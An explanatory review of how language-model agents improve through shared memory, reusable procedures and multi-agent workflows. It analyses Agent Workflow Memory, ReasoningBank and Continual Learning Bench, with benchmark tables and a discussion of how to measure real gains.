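# Shared memory and multi-agent workflows: how language-model agents accumulate capability

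## How agents can improve while the model stays the same

A language-model agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop. The model receives a task and proposes an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. The program carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next action. This repeats until the task ends. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training, usually stay fixed while people use it. Since about 2023, researchers have built agents that do better on later tasks than on earlier ones without changing the model. These agents keep notes on what worked, pass notes and tools to other agents, or divide a large job among several copies.

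Part of the appeal of giving an agent a file of notes is that it takes almost no compute compared with training a larger model. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, give the example of Meta's Llama 3.1. Going from the version with 70 billion weights to the one with 405 billion raised training from 7.0 million to 30.84 million GPU hours and added 2.6 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Strong models have little room to improve on MMLU, so the example understates the benefit of a larger model. It is unclear how the gains from notes accumulate. Notes might improve an agent once and then add nothing, add a little with every task, or compound, so that what an agent has already learned speeds up what it learns next.

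### The model and the software around it

Guo and colleagues describe an agent as a model, called the backbone, coupled to a harness, the software that surrounds it. The harness turns raw results such as terminal output or screenshots into input the model can use. It also selects what goes into each model call, runs the agent loop, executes actions, keeps files and records, and checks the work through tests and permissions. Putting the same backbone in a different harness therefore produces a different agent.

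*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function from a context to an output. The context is everything supplied in one call, and the context window is the limit on its length. The model retains nothing between calls. It appears to remember earlier steps in a task because the harness sends the same text again. In the coding agent Qwen Code, for example, every new call begins with the instructions and all earlier reasoning, tool calls and results (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*). The full record of one attempt, including its observations, actions and outcome, is called a trajectory. On long tasks, the trajectory can outgrow the window. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared three coding harnesses that handle this differently. With mini-SWE-agent, the attempt stops, while Claude Code and OpenCode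 automatically condense the history as it grows.

When a task ends, the harness starts the next one with an empty history. The model's weights haven't changed, so the agent makes the same mistakes about as often as before. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* that without some way to record and reuse experience, "every episode leaves the agent unchanged". Most of the terms for describing such memory come from their survey. Internal memory is stored in the weights and in the model's temporary states. External memory is stored outside the model, in text files or databases that an agent can read and write, and it lasts from one session to the next without retraining. Within external memory, episodic memory holds records of particular attempts, semantic memory holds facts, and procedural memory holds ways of doing things. Working memory is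 whatever is currently in the context window.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, write the agent's choice as a = π(o, m, Q), where a is the action, o the current observation, m the material retrieved from memory, Q the task, and π the policy, the rule that turns these inputs into an action. If nobody changes the weights or the harness, π is fixed. Given the same task and observation, the agent can then act differently only because m has changed, or by chance, since models choose their words partly at random.

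Developers can also change π by editing the harness instead of the weights, but the evidence on how much this helps is mixed. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code on 50 bug-fixing tasks with the model held fixed. Later releases did not fix significantly more bugs, but they used nearly twice as many tokens, the word fragments by which providers charge. Liu and Han ran seven models through their three harnesses and found that no harness was consistently best. OpenCode trailed both others by 8 to 9 points on one model and led mini-SWE-agent by 14 on another. *Self-Harness* (2026), however, reports a rise from 44.4% to 85.0% for one model on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps, after agents edited their own harness. Because harness changes can shift scores by as much as about 40 points, a test of memory has to keep the rest of the harness the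 same.

### The experience loop

Suppose an agent repairs bugs in a company's code, and its first task is to fix a failing test. When it tries to run the test, it gets an obscure error and spends 25 model calls finding out that the test needs a database that nobody has started. Then it fixes the bug. The harness records the trajectory, which then has to be judged a success or a failure. Here the test suite passes, so the trajectory counts as a success. Many tasks have no such check, so designers ask a language model to judge the trajectory instead. ReasoningBank, an earlier memory system described in *Learning on the Job* (2026), works this way and draws lessons from failures as well as successes. A model's verdict is weaker evidence than a passing test because the model can make the same mistakes as the agent.

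The next step is distilling, in which another model call reduces a trajectory of perhaps 60,000 tokens to one line: "Start the database with this script before running the tests." The harness stores the line, ideally merging it with older notes on the same point and deleting any that it replaces. When the second task arrives, the harness retrieves relevant notes. In the most common method, according to Huang and colleagues, software converts every note and the new task into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings, then copies the few notes closest to the task into the context. The agent then acts again, using one call where it previously needed 25.

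Hu and colleagues divide the middle of this cycle into three operations on the memory: formation (distilling), evolution (merging, correcting and discarding what is stored) and retrieval. Systems differ in all three. Some store whole successful trajectories, while others store runnable code or a short list of advice. Condensing saves space, but *AECG* (2026) notes that repeated rewriting by a model can discard evidence or introduce false rules.

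Retrieved notes also add to the model's input. If a harness resends the whole context at every call, 500 tokens of notes add 20,000 input tokens over a 40-call task, before any discount for repeated text. In the database example, the notes save many times more tokens than they add. Notes about a different repository would add just as many tokens and might mislead the agent.

The loop's output is also its input. An agent with good notes may finish a task it would otherwise have failed, and the trajectory of that success, which no earlier agent could have produced, then goes into the store. If capability compounds, it does so through this process, which can also spread false notes.

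### Inheritance, sharing and division of work

With inheritance, agents attempt tasks one after another, and each starts with the procedures, tools or code that its predecessors left.

Agents that are active during the same period can share experience through a common store. Ten agents that each do one task and pool their notes gather as many trajectories as one agent doing ten tasks, in roughly a tenth of the time. But if they all start together, none of the ten attempts benefits from the other nine. Sharing therefore mainly saves time, unless the agents use the pooled notes on further tasks. With several agents, designers must also decide where to store experience and which agent uses it. Huang and colleagues describe three layouts. Private stores make each agent easy to check, but agents repeatedly write the same notes. A common pool avoids this duplication but fills with noise and needs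 rules for conflicting entries. Hybrids keep a private layer and a shared one and use a policy to decide where each new item goes.

Dividing work among agents doesn't require memory. An orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to others, splits a task into parts, hands each part to an agent with its own context window, and combines the results. Any benefit appears on the first run, and the same team should do about as well on the same task a week later unless it has stored something in the meantime. For example, it can store a record of "who knows what" among its agents, which *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) calls transactive memory. The orchestrator can consult this record when it assigns the parts.

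Many systems use more than one of these routes, which makes it hard to tell which one caused an improvement. If a team with a shared store beats a single agent without one, the gain may come from the team or from the store. Separating the two effects takes four runs on the same budget: a single agent and a team, each with and without the store.

Papers use the word "workflow" for two things. Huang and colleagues count a "reusable workflow" such as search, read, extract, cite as procedural memory. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) likewise lists workflows with guidelines, manuals and scripts as things agents distil from experience. Guo and colleagues instead describe agentic workflows as sequencing model calls, retrieval, tool use and branching around the model. A procedure is a routine drawn from past attempts that stays in the store between tasks. Agent Workflow Memory stores procedures,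 despite its name. A workflow in the stricter sense is the arrangement by which agents divide, hand over and check work, and it operates only while a task runs.

### Measuring a gain

An agent that scores 40% on its first ten tasks and 60% on its next ten may have learned something. It may also have met easier tasks. The measure that deals with this comes from Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, who define the gain on task t as

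g_t = r_t(with experience) − r_t(without experience)

where r_t is the score on that task. Both terms use the same system and the same task, and the only difference is whether the system can draw on its earlier attempts. Whatever makes the task easy or hard enters both terms and cancels.

Subtracting the score an agent gets without memory can reverse the conclusion about whether it improved. Suppose the agent above, run with an empty store, scores 39% on the first ten tasks and 59% on the next ten. Its gain from memory is one point on both sets, so its score rose because the later tasks were easier. Now suppose the tasks get harder, and another agent's score falls from 60% to 50%, while the same agent without memory falls from 60% to 30%. Its gain from memory has risen from zero to 20 points even though its score has fallen.

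Random variation between runs does not cancel out, however. Liu and Han ran the same agents twice with nothing changed and compared the results task by task. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes in real software projects, a median of 13% of tasks changed outcome, as many as when they swapped the harness. They calculate that an experiment with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of about 12 percentage points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. A 3-point gain from one run on 50 tasks is therefore almost no evidence of a real improvement, and a good part of the research on agent memory uses experiments of about that size.

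### One-off gains, accumulation and compounding

Let C stand for an agent's current capability on some scale, and let a round be one pass through the experience loop, whether that covers one task or a hundred. A simple growth rule is

gain per round = r × C^b

Here r is a constant that sets the pace (unrelated to the score r_t), and b determines how much the next gain depends on the capability already reached. Every round adds the same amount if b = 0 and the same percentage if b = 1. Any b above zero counts as compounding, because a higher C makes the next gain larger. When b is below zero, each gain makes the next one smaller.

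This "gain per round" is the change from one round to the next, while g_t is the total gap between the agent and its memoryless twin. If the twin stays at 10 and the agent has reached 15, the average g_t is 5, and the growth rule describes how much that 5 rises in the next round. A one-off gain makes g_t jump once and then stay level. Under accumulation, g_t keeps rising at whatever rate, and under compounding, each rise is larger than the last.

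The table starts every case at C = 10 with a gain of 1 in the first round.

| Pattern | After 1 round | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off gain | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Gain halves each round | 11 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| Constant gain of 1 | 11 | 12 | 15 | 20 |
| Growth of 10% a round | 11 | 12.1 | 16.1 | 25.9 |

No single value of b fits the halving case. It approaches 12 and never passes it, as expected if an environment holds a limited number of facts to discover. Once the notes cover the database, the build script and a few odd settings, little is left to write down. A constant gain fits a stream of unrelated task types, each adding a procedure that helps with nothing else. Growth of 10% would require stored procedures to make new ones easier to find. Compounding can also be milder. With b = 0.5 and the same first step, ten rounds end near 22.2.

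All four patterns are identical after one round, so an experiment that compares an agent before and after a single round of learning cannot distinguish them. Steady accumulation and 10% growth differ by 0.1 after two rounds and by 1.1 after five. If the same agent's score varies by one unit between runs, an experiment needs at least five rounds, and preferably ten, for the difference to mean much.

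The steps can also grow for reasons other than the memory. The experimenter may have allowed more model calls in later rounds, or the provider may have updated the model during the experiment. Running an otherwise identical agent without memory in every round, with the same budget as the agent with memory, guards against both.

### Scores with a ceiling

Most benchmarks report the share of tasks solved, which cannot pass 100%. If an agent halves its failure rate every round, from 40% to 20%, 10% and 5%, its success rate rises from 60% to 80%, 90% and 95%. The gains shrink from 20 points to 10 and then 5, the same pattern as the halving row in the table. But the average number of tasks per failure doubles every round, from 2.5 to 5, 10 and 20. Whether the agent's improvement compounds therefore depends on the scale used to measure it. Researchers should choose that scale before they see the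 results, based on how people will use the agent.

Strong models already score close to the maximum on well-known tests. Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 93% and 95% of 391 SWE-bench Verified tasks in each of Liu and Han's three harnesses, so even a perfect memory could add no more than 7 points. Liu and Han also cite an experiment in which one unchanged agent ran ten times on the same benchmark and its scores differed by up to 6 points.

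Comparing error rates as ratios avoids part of the problem, because a drop from 4% to 2% then counts as much as a drop from 40% to 20%. This requires many tasks, though, since a 2% error rate means only one failure in a set of 50. Cost per task keeps changing after the success rate has levelled off, and it reflects gains like the 24 saved calls in the database example. It also has a floor at zero, so changes in it should be compared as ratios too. These comparisons are of little use unless the quality of the work stays the same.

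Guo and colleagues point to another measure, which is how long a task an agent can complete at a fixed success rate, counted in human working time. This measure has no upper limit, and it magnifies small improvements in reliability. If a task consists of independent steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, an agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. At 99.5% the number is 138, so an improvement of half a percentage point per step, too small to notice in most score tables, doubles the length. Real steps are not independent and agents recover from some errors, so the arithmetic is only a guide. The measure's practical weakness is that somebody has to build and time the long tasks.

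Open-ended scores, such as the profit of a simulated business or the speed of a program the agent is optimising, have no fixed maximum either. They can show whether one system's successive improvements are getting larger, but they cannot be used to compare growth rates across different kinds of task, because each score has its own units and doubling profit may be much easier than doubling speed.

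## Reusing successful procedures: Agent Workflow Memory

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) gave an early and clear measurement of how much inherited procedures help an agent. Its method, AWM, lets a web-browsing agent turn its successful attempts into short written procedures and read them before later tasks. Voyager (2023), a forerunner, was an agent that played the video game Minecraft and saved working routines as code in a skill library for later use.

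### From attempts to procedures

The agent's memory M is text in the prompt. At the start it holds only descriptions of the built-in actions, such as clicking and typing. An experience is the instruction for one task together with the trajectory of the attempt. An induction step I takes a set of experiences E and produces a set of procedures W, which the harness adds to the memory:

I(E) → W, then M + W → M_w

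From then on the model reads M_w whenever it chooses an action.

The induction step uses another call to a language model to extract sub-routines that recur across tasks. Each procedure has a short description of its goal and at least two steps. Each step contains a description of the page, the reasoning behind the action, and the action as code. The model is also instructed to replace specific values with named variables. From the task "Buy dry cat food on Amazon and deliver to my address", it should extract the routine for finding a product, with "{product-name}" in place of "dry cat food". The model sometimes leaves a specific value in place. One published procedure, for a forum site, includes an instruction to click element 42, which is a button on one page but may be something else on another.

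In the offline version, the harness puts all the solved examples for one website into a single prompt. The model writes procedures from them once, and the memory stays fixed throughout the test. The online version needs no examples. The agent attempts the test tasks one after another, and after each one a language model reads the trajectory and labels it a success or a failure. The model turns only the successes into procedures, which are added to the memory before the next task. The method doesn't use the benchmark's own checker, so the agent never receives its real score. Wang and colleagues ran the method separately for each website, which kept the memory to about seven procedures on average.

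### A short procedure inside a longer one

On a map site, one of the test sites, the agent solves some early tasks that involve looking up a place, and the induction step produces a procedure called "Find a place by its name". When a later task asks for a place's zip code, the agent follows this procedure to get to the place and then works out the remaining steps itself. From this attempt, the model writes a longer procedure, "Get the zip code of a place", which begins with the older one. Wang and colleagues call this a snowball effect.

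The snowball would be compounding if having the short procedure made the agent more likely to obtain the long one. The example doesn't establish that, because the model may well have found the zip code without help. One test would be to delete the short procedure and count how often the agent still obtained the long one. Wang and colleagues present the example as a case study, and their learning curve is better evidence on compounding.

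### WebArena and the learning curve

WebArena is a set of 812 tasks on five websites, with automatic checks of whether the agent achieved each task's goal. AWM solved 35.5% of them with GPT-4 as its underlying model and learning online.

| Compared with | Tasks solved | AWM's lead in points | AWM's relative lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserGym agent, same page input as AWM | 15.0% | 20.5 | 137% |
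| BrowserGym agent, pages also given as HTML | 23.5% | 12.0 | 51% |
| SteP, with 14 procedures written by people | 33.0% | 2.5 | 8% |

Wang and colleagues emphasize the 51% relative gain, but the agent that solved 15.0% of tasks is closer to AWM without memory, because it reads pages in the same form. AWM solved 20.5 percentage points more than that agent. AWM also needed fewer actions per task (5.9 against 7.9), not counting the extra model calls for judging attempts and writing procedures. Its overall lead over SteP was narrow, but results differed widely between sites. SteP's human-written procedures did better on the shop (37.0% against 30.8%) and the forum (59.0% against 50.9%), while AWM did much better on the map (43.3% against 30.0%).

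For the map site, Wang and colleagues plot the share of tasks solved so far. The curve climbs steeply over roughly the first 40 tasks and then flattens. Its largest lead over the baseline is 22.5 points. A running average responds slowly to change, but it would keep climbing if the agent were still getting much better. The agent continued to write more advanced procedures after the first 40 tasks, but they didn't noticeably raise its success rate, so there is no sign that its gains compounded.

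The curve may bend so early because WebArena's designers made many tasks from the same template by changing the names and values. The map site has about 110 tasks from about 32 templates, so an agent that takes them in random order will have seen most of the templates by the fortieth task. To test whether AWM only helps with near-copies, Wang and colleagues ran it on 197 tasks, each from a different template. It solved 33.2%, against 20.5% for the BrowserGym agent with the same input. That lead of 12.7 points is smaller than the 20.5 points on the full set, so near-copies probably account for part of the full-set gain. The agent also had less to learn from in this test, with far fewer tasks per site (24 to 51).

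### Mind2Web and unfamiliar websites

Mind2Web consists of recorded tasks, each with a fixed number of steps. The agent predicts each step, and a step counts as correct if both the page element and the action are right. With GPT-4 and offline procedures, AWM got 45.1% of steps right, against 36.2% for an earlier method called MindAct, a gain of 8.9 points, or 24.6% in relative terms. A task counts as solved only if every step is right, and by that measure AWM scored 4.8% and MindAct 2.0%. The relative gain is 140%, but the absolute gain is only 2.8 points, and both agents failed more than 95% of the tasks. In their conclusion, Wang and colleagues mistakenly describe the 24.6% as a gain in task success.

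Only some of the 8.9 points come from the procedures. MindAct presents each step as a multiple-choice question, while AWM uses the prompt format of Synapse, a method that shows the model whole solved examples. With GPT-3.5, the model for which all three have results, MindAct got 17.4% of steps right, Synapse 30.6% and AWM 34.6%. Changing the format and adding whole examples therefore raised the score by 13.2 points, and replacing those examples with procedures raised it by another 4.0.

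The transfer tests use websites, and then whole subject areas, that the training examples don't cover. The table gives the percentage of steps that each method got right.

| Test tasks | MindAct | AWM offline | AWM online |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks on familiar websites | 36.2 | 45.1 | 43.6 |
| New websites | 30.1 | 33.7 | 33.9 |
| New domains | 18.6 | 32.6 | 35.5 |

Wang and colleagues say that their margin grows as the test tasks move further from the training data. The margin is largest on new domains, at 14.0 to 16.9 points, but smallest on new websites, at 3.6 to 3.8 points. On new websites, the online version also completed fewer whole tasks than MindAct (1.6% against 2.0%).

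Only the offline column shows whether procedures transfer between sites, since the online agent learns its procedures on the new site itself. For the new domains, Wang and colleagues picked the offline procedures at random from the training set, and the agent still gained 14 points. General routines such as "search, then pick the best match" may carry over from a travel site to a forum, or the prompt format may account for much of the gain, as the GPT-3.5 results suggest. Testing an agent with the same prompt but no procedures would have settled which explanation was right.

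Two other experiments in Agent Workflow Memory suggest that the content of the procedures mattered less than one might expect, and that adding more did not always help. On WebArena, a simple rule replaced the model that writes procedures. The rule discarded duplicate trajectories and invalid clicks and kept the rest whole. The success rate was 35.6%, practically the same as with the model's abstract procedures. On Mind2Web, the agent received offline and online procedures together. The combination never beat the better of the two used separately, and on new websites it did worse than either.

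### Learning from failures

AWM discards failed attempts, but *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also learns from them. After each task, a model judges the attempt and writes several memory items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and some lines of advice. These items record strategies to repeat from successes and warnings from failures. On WebArena's shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 39.0% without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes alone, and 49.7% with lessons from failures as well. The gain from adding failures is about six tasks out of 187, which is weak evidence on its own. Adding failures to AWM lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%, presumably because a routine copied from a failed attempt repeats the mistake.

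Ouyang and colleagues also reran AWM on newer models. This table gives the percentage of WebArena tasks solved, excluding those on the map site, which had technical problems.

| Backbone | No memory | AWM | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 40.8 | 46.3 |

AWM's gains in this rerun were 3.6, 0.9 and −0.9 points, compared with 20.5 points with GPT-4. Newer models may already know most of what AWM's procedures contain. The rerun may also understate AWM's benefit, since researchers seldom tune a rival's method as carefully as their own. ReasoningBank gained 4.6 to 8.3 points on the same tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 34.2% to 38.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 54.0% to 57.4%.

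The paper's section on extra computing comes closest to a claim of compounding. There the agent attempts each task several times, and the model compares the attempts before it writes its notes. Going from one attempt to five, with the best one counted, raised success on the shopping tasks from 49.7% to 55.1% with ReasoningBank and from 39.0% to 42.2% without memory. The advantage from memory grew from 10.7 to 12.9 points. Ouyang and colleagues describe a positive feedback loop in which better notes and better attempts improve each other. Their results show that memory and repeated attempts work well together, at five times the number of attempts, but they did not measure whether the gain grows from round to round.

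*Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a third system, which sorts its lessons more finely. Suppose an agent has to empty a shopping cart and check out. If it removes the items one at a time, the system writes an optimisation tip to use the command that empties the whole cart. If checkout fails for lack of a payment method and the agent then adds one, the system writes a recovery tip. A clean run yields a strategy tip, such as checking the cart, address and payment before starting. The system also tries to trace a failure to the decision that caused it, which may come a dozen steps before the error appears. It then merges overlapping tips and retrieves the relevant ones for later tasks.

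Fang and colleagues report gains on AppWorld of up to 14.3 points on held-out tasks and up to 28.5 points on complex ones. The second figure is a relative increase of 149%, which implies a rise from about 19% to about 48%. These scores are the share of scenarios in which the agent succeeds on every variant of the task, a stricter measure that rewards consistency more than an ordinary success rate does. Like Ouyang and colleagues, Fang and colleagues describe a self-reinforcing cycle, but one comparison of scores with and without tips can't distinguish such a cycle from a one-off gain.

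### Procedures written by people and by models

All of these systems assume that a model can write useful procedures. *SkillsBench* (2026) measures how much agents benefit from skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. In the latest edition, with 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and harness, skills curated by people raised success rates by 16.6 points on average, with gains ranging from 4.1 to 25.7 points depending on the combination. Concise procedures worked better than exhaustive documentation.

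The best-known finding about skills that models write for themselves comes from an earlier edition, with 86 tasks and seven combinations. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that agents using those skills scored 1.3 points lower on average than agents with no skills, which is best read as no benefit. Even skills written by people lowered scores on 16 of 84 tasks, by up to 39.3 points. The −1.3 is not comparable with the newer 16.6 because the tasks changed. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) finds that the current tasks share only 79 with an earlier set of 86, and some of those have different instructions, skills or environments.

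So models appear to benefit from good procedures much more reliably than they write them. AWM's narrow win over SteP seems to conflict with this, but SteP used only 14 human-written procedures for all of WebArena, whereas SkillsBench supplies skills for each task. The −1.3 result may also not apply to AWM, which writes a procedure only after a judge has accepted an attempt.

Agents in SkillsBench also do little searching for the skills they need. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reran 84 of its tasks under harder conditions. Performance dropped substantially when agents had to decide whether to load the curated skills, and dropped again when the researchers mixed in irrelevant ones from a collection of 34,000. An agent with a growing store of its own procedures also has to choose which ones to use.

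### Altering the stored experience

An agent that does better with notes than without them may not be using what the notes say. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* by tampering with the notes. They distinguish raw experience (whole past trajectories) from condensed experience (the lessons drawn from them). In different runs, they deleted the content but left the heading, shuffled the steps of a trajectory, inserted unrelated lessons, or replaced the text with strings of symbols. If the agent relies on the content, its score should fall.

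Zhao and colleagues found that altering the raw trajectories in an agent's memory usually changed its behavior. One system they tested, G-Memory, gives a team of agents both trajectories and lessons. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, it succeeded 78.4% of the time with one large open model. Its success rate fell to 47.8% when they replaced its curated example trajectories with irrelevant ones, but only to 77.6% when they replaced the lessons with symbols. The difference was smaller on question-answering tasks, where a model can often rely on what it learned in training.

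ReasoningBank stores only lessons. Removing its memory lowered success on all four WebArena sites tested, but irrelevant lessons, and even meaningless symbols, did nearly as well as the real lessons and sometimes slightly better. This held for four different models. As noted earlier, ReasoningBank's judge was right about only 72.7% of attempts, and Ouyang and colleagues found that success hardly changed as they varied its accuracy between 70% and 90%. They took this as a sign of robustness, but the same result would also be expected if the content of the lessons made little difference.

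A comparison with and without memory therefore isn't enough to show that an agent has learned from its experience. The gain has two parts:

gain = (score with real notes − score with dummy notes) + (score with dummy notes − score with no notes)

The first bracket is the contribution of the content, and the second is the effect of having any such block of text in the prompt, which may, for instance, make the model more careful. The first bracket is large for G-Memory's trajectories, but most of the gain from ReasoningBank's lessons seems to fall in the second. That part of the gain cannot accumulate, because a dummy note is equally useful however many tasks the agent has completed.

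I would put less weight on some of these tests than on others.

In Zhao and colleagues' "corrupted" lessons, error codes replace only a few words, so an agent could still read the lessons, follow them and get the benefit. The samples are also small. On a site with 106 tasks, the sampling error of a success rate near 50% is about 5 points, as large as much of ReasoningBank's gain, so the experiment could miss a benefit of a few points from the lessons' content.

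A stored lesson can change what an agent does, whether or not it leads to the right answer. In one case, a user asked what refund to expect, including the shipping fee, for an order cancelled in 2022. A lesson advised against opening an order's details if the total was already visible, so the agent reported the visible total of $2,126.32. The evaluator rejected this answer as incomplete. Without the lesson, the agent opened the details of a different order and reported $365.42, split into items and shipping, which the evaluator accepted.

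Zhao and colleagues did not tamper with AWM's procedures. They class the procedures as condensed experience, but these spell out pages, reasoning and actions step by step, so they also have much in common with raw trajectories. AWM's gain with GPT-4 could therefore come mostly from the procedures' content, mostly from their format, or from a mixture of the two.

A follow-up from the same group, *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that timing matters too. The agent could choose when to request stored experience, instead of receiving it in the prompt from the start. When the researchers answered some agents' requests with nothing, scores fell by 1.3 to 8.0 points in all 12 comparisons, which covered two memory systems, two models and three benchmarks. Scores were even lower in 10 of the 12 when agents received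 real experience at random moments. Stored experience therefore helps when it arrives at the right point. However, no run answered requests with irrelevant text, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the content.

The stronger models seldom requested AWM's procedures. Qwen3-32B made 2.62 requests per ALFWorld task, while GPT-5.2 made none on ALFWorld or on WebShop, a simulated online store. Because GPT-5.2 never requested the procedures, they could not improve its score on either benchmark.

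## Testing whether memory produces learning: Continual Learning Bench

GPT-5.2 probably didn't use AWM's procedures on WebShop because it could already shop online without them. Even a good memory can't add much on tasks like that. For Continual Learning Bench (CL-Bench, June 2026), Asawa and colleagues therefore wrote tasks that depend on facts unlikely to be in a model's training data, such as the layout of a scrambled database or the habits of a particular poker opponent. The agent has to discover these facts during the test, and the benchmark measures how much they help it later.

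### Six sequences with something to discover

CL-Bench has six tasks. Each is a sequence of problems in one environment, and there are 301 problems in all.

| Task | Problems | What the agent can discover | What changes along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 | The 13 channels in use, many of them silent for long periods | Narrow channels start transmitting in later stages |
| Bug fixing | 19 | Layout and test commands of two Python projects | The second project replaces the first after nine bugs |
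| Survival estimates for a fictional disease | 20 | Traits that predict survival | Five studies, each with its own variables and a biased sample |
| Database questions | 40 | Table layout, units and gaps | A migration after question 20 |
| Poker | 120 | The fixed strategies of three opponents | The opponent changes four times |
| Furniture sales forecasts | 12 | Growth rates by product and city | A different store's data each year, with new irrelevant columns |

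To qualify for CL-Bench, a task had to be hard enough that agents initially scored well below the maximum. Its problems also had to share a structure that an agent could discover, and the early problems had to provide information useful for later ones. A series of problems from an existing benchmark would not qualify, because benchmark designers usually try to make problems unrelated. Two or three specialists reviewed each task for realism and for whether memory should help an agent improve. The bug-fixing task fits the conditions least well. Its two projects, tablib and tenacity, are public, so models may know the code from training.

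The changes partway through require the agent to handle its memory differently. After the database migration, the agent has to discard the knowledge that is no longer correct. In poker, two of the opponents come back later, so an agent that discards its notes when the opponent changes loses information it could use again.

### Forty questions about one database

The database holds Amazon reviews of office products, electronics and musical instruments in ten tables. Asawa and colleagues disguised the table and column names, so electronics reviews are in "g2_reviews" and the "vrf" column shows whether a purchase was verified. Electronics prices are in whole cents, while prices in the other two groups are in dollars. A query that works for guitars can therefore give an answer 100 times too large for headphones.

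For each question, the agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers. A correct answer scores 1 − q/15, where q is the number of queries used, and a wrong answer scores 0. For question eight, the agent must count the verified purchases in the electronics data. An agent that has noted the table and column names can answer after one query and score 0.93. If an agent without those notes needs two more queries to find the names, it scores 0.80. Each saved query adds only 0.07, so knowledge of the database helps mainly when it turns a wrong answer into a right one. The results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 fit this pattern, since the agent rarely scored very high with its history but often scored zero without it.

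After question 20, the migration adds a new column with updated prices for electronics and keeps the old one. Queries on the old column still run and return believable but outdated prices. The migration also blanks out 30% of the old review dates for musical instruments, so a query that relies on them counts too few reviews without producing an error. An agent that rechecks its notes only after an error message will miss both changes.

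### Normalised gain

The six tasks have different scoring scales. Poker counts the big blinds won per hand (a big blind is the larger forced bet), while radio monitoring rates how closely the reported channels match the true ones, from 0 to 1. To average across the tasks, Asawa and colleagues divide each gain by the room that the agent had to improve:

normalised gain = (mean score with experience − mean score without) / (maximum score − mean score without)

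Suppose an agent averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1. Its normalised gain is 0.15/0.60 = 0.25, meaning that experience removed a quarter of the shortfall from the maximum. An agent that goes from 0.80 to 0.85 also gets 0.25, although its raw gain is a third as large.

Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, had the best result on the database task. It averaged 0.551 per question with experience and 0.205 without, a normalised gain of 43.6% (0.346/0.795).

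Agents often can't reach the maximum in this formula. To score 1 on the database task, an agent would have to answer all 40 questions without running a query, which is impossible even with perfect knowledge of the layout because it still has to look up the numbers. If the maximum were instead the score for using one query per question, Claude Code's gain would be about 48%. In radio monitoring, the scoring counts all 13 channels from the first scan, when most have barely transmitted. A normalised gain of 25% therefore doesn't mean that an agent learned a quarter of what it could have. Nobody knows yet what a very good learner would score, although the benchmark's public leaderboard mentions work on measuring human performance on some of the tasks.

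### The systems and their scores

The simplest system, which Asawa and colleagues call in-context learning, keeps every earlier problem, action and result from the task in the context window. A second system gives the model a notepad, which it updates at every turn and sees again at the next. Mem0 extracts short memories automatically at each step and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE maintains a playbook of lessons and updates it after every problem. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each keep one long conversation per task and condense it as it grows.

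Asawa and colleagues tested 12 combinations of system and model. They ran each one five times per task, except Codex, which had only one run on most tasks. They shuffled the problems within each stage where the task allowed it. The table shows normalised gains from the June 2026 paper, with 95% margins, beside those on the public leaderboard for version 1.0 of the tasks. Reward, also from the paper, measures a system's overall performance on a scale where GPT-5.4 without memory scores 0% and the maximum is 100%. Cost is for one pass through all six tasks.

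| System | Model | Gain, paper (%) | Gain, leaderboard (%) | Reward, paper (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 24.1 | 22.3 | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 24.1 | 19.0 | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 22.4 | 15.1 | $18.3 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 18.9 | 20.1 | $18.4 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | 19.5 | 10.2 | $49.6 |
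| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 18.2 | 3.5 | $31.5 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 ± 3.8 | 15.5 | 8.0 | $7.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6 | 12.0 | 6.6 | $27.2 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 ± 3.0 | 8.1 | −0.2 | $13.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 7.7 | 4.6 | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 15.6 | 8.0 | $14.3 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 ± 3.8 | 3.6 | −5.6 | $15.2 |

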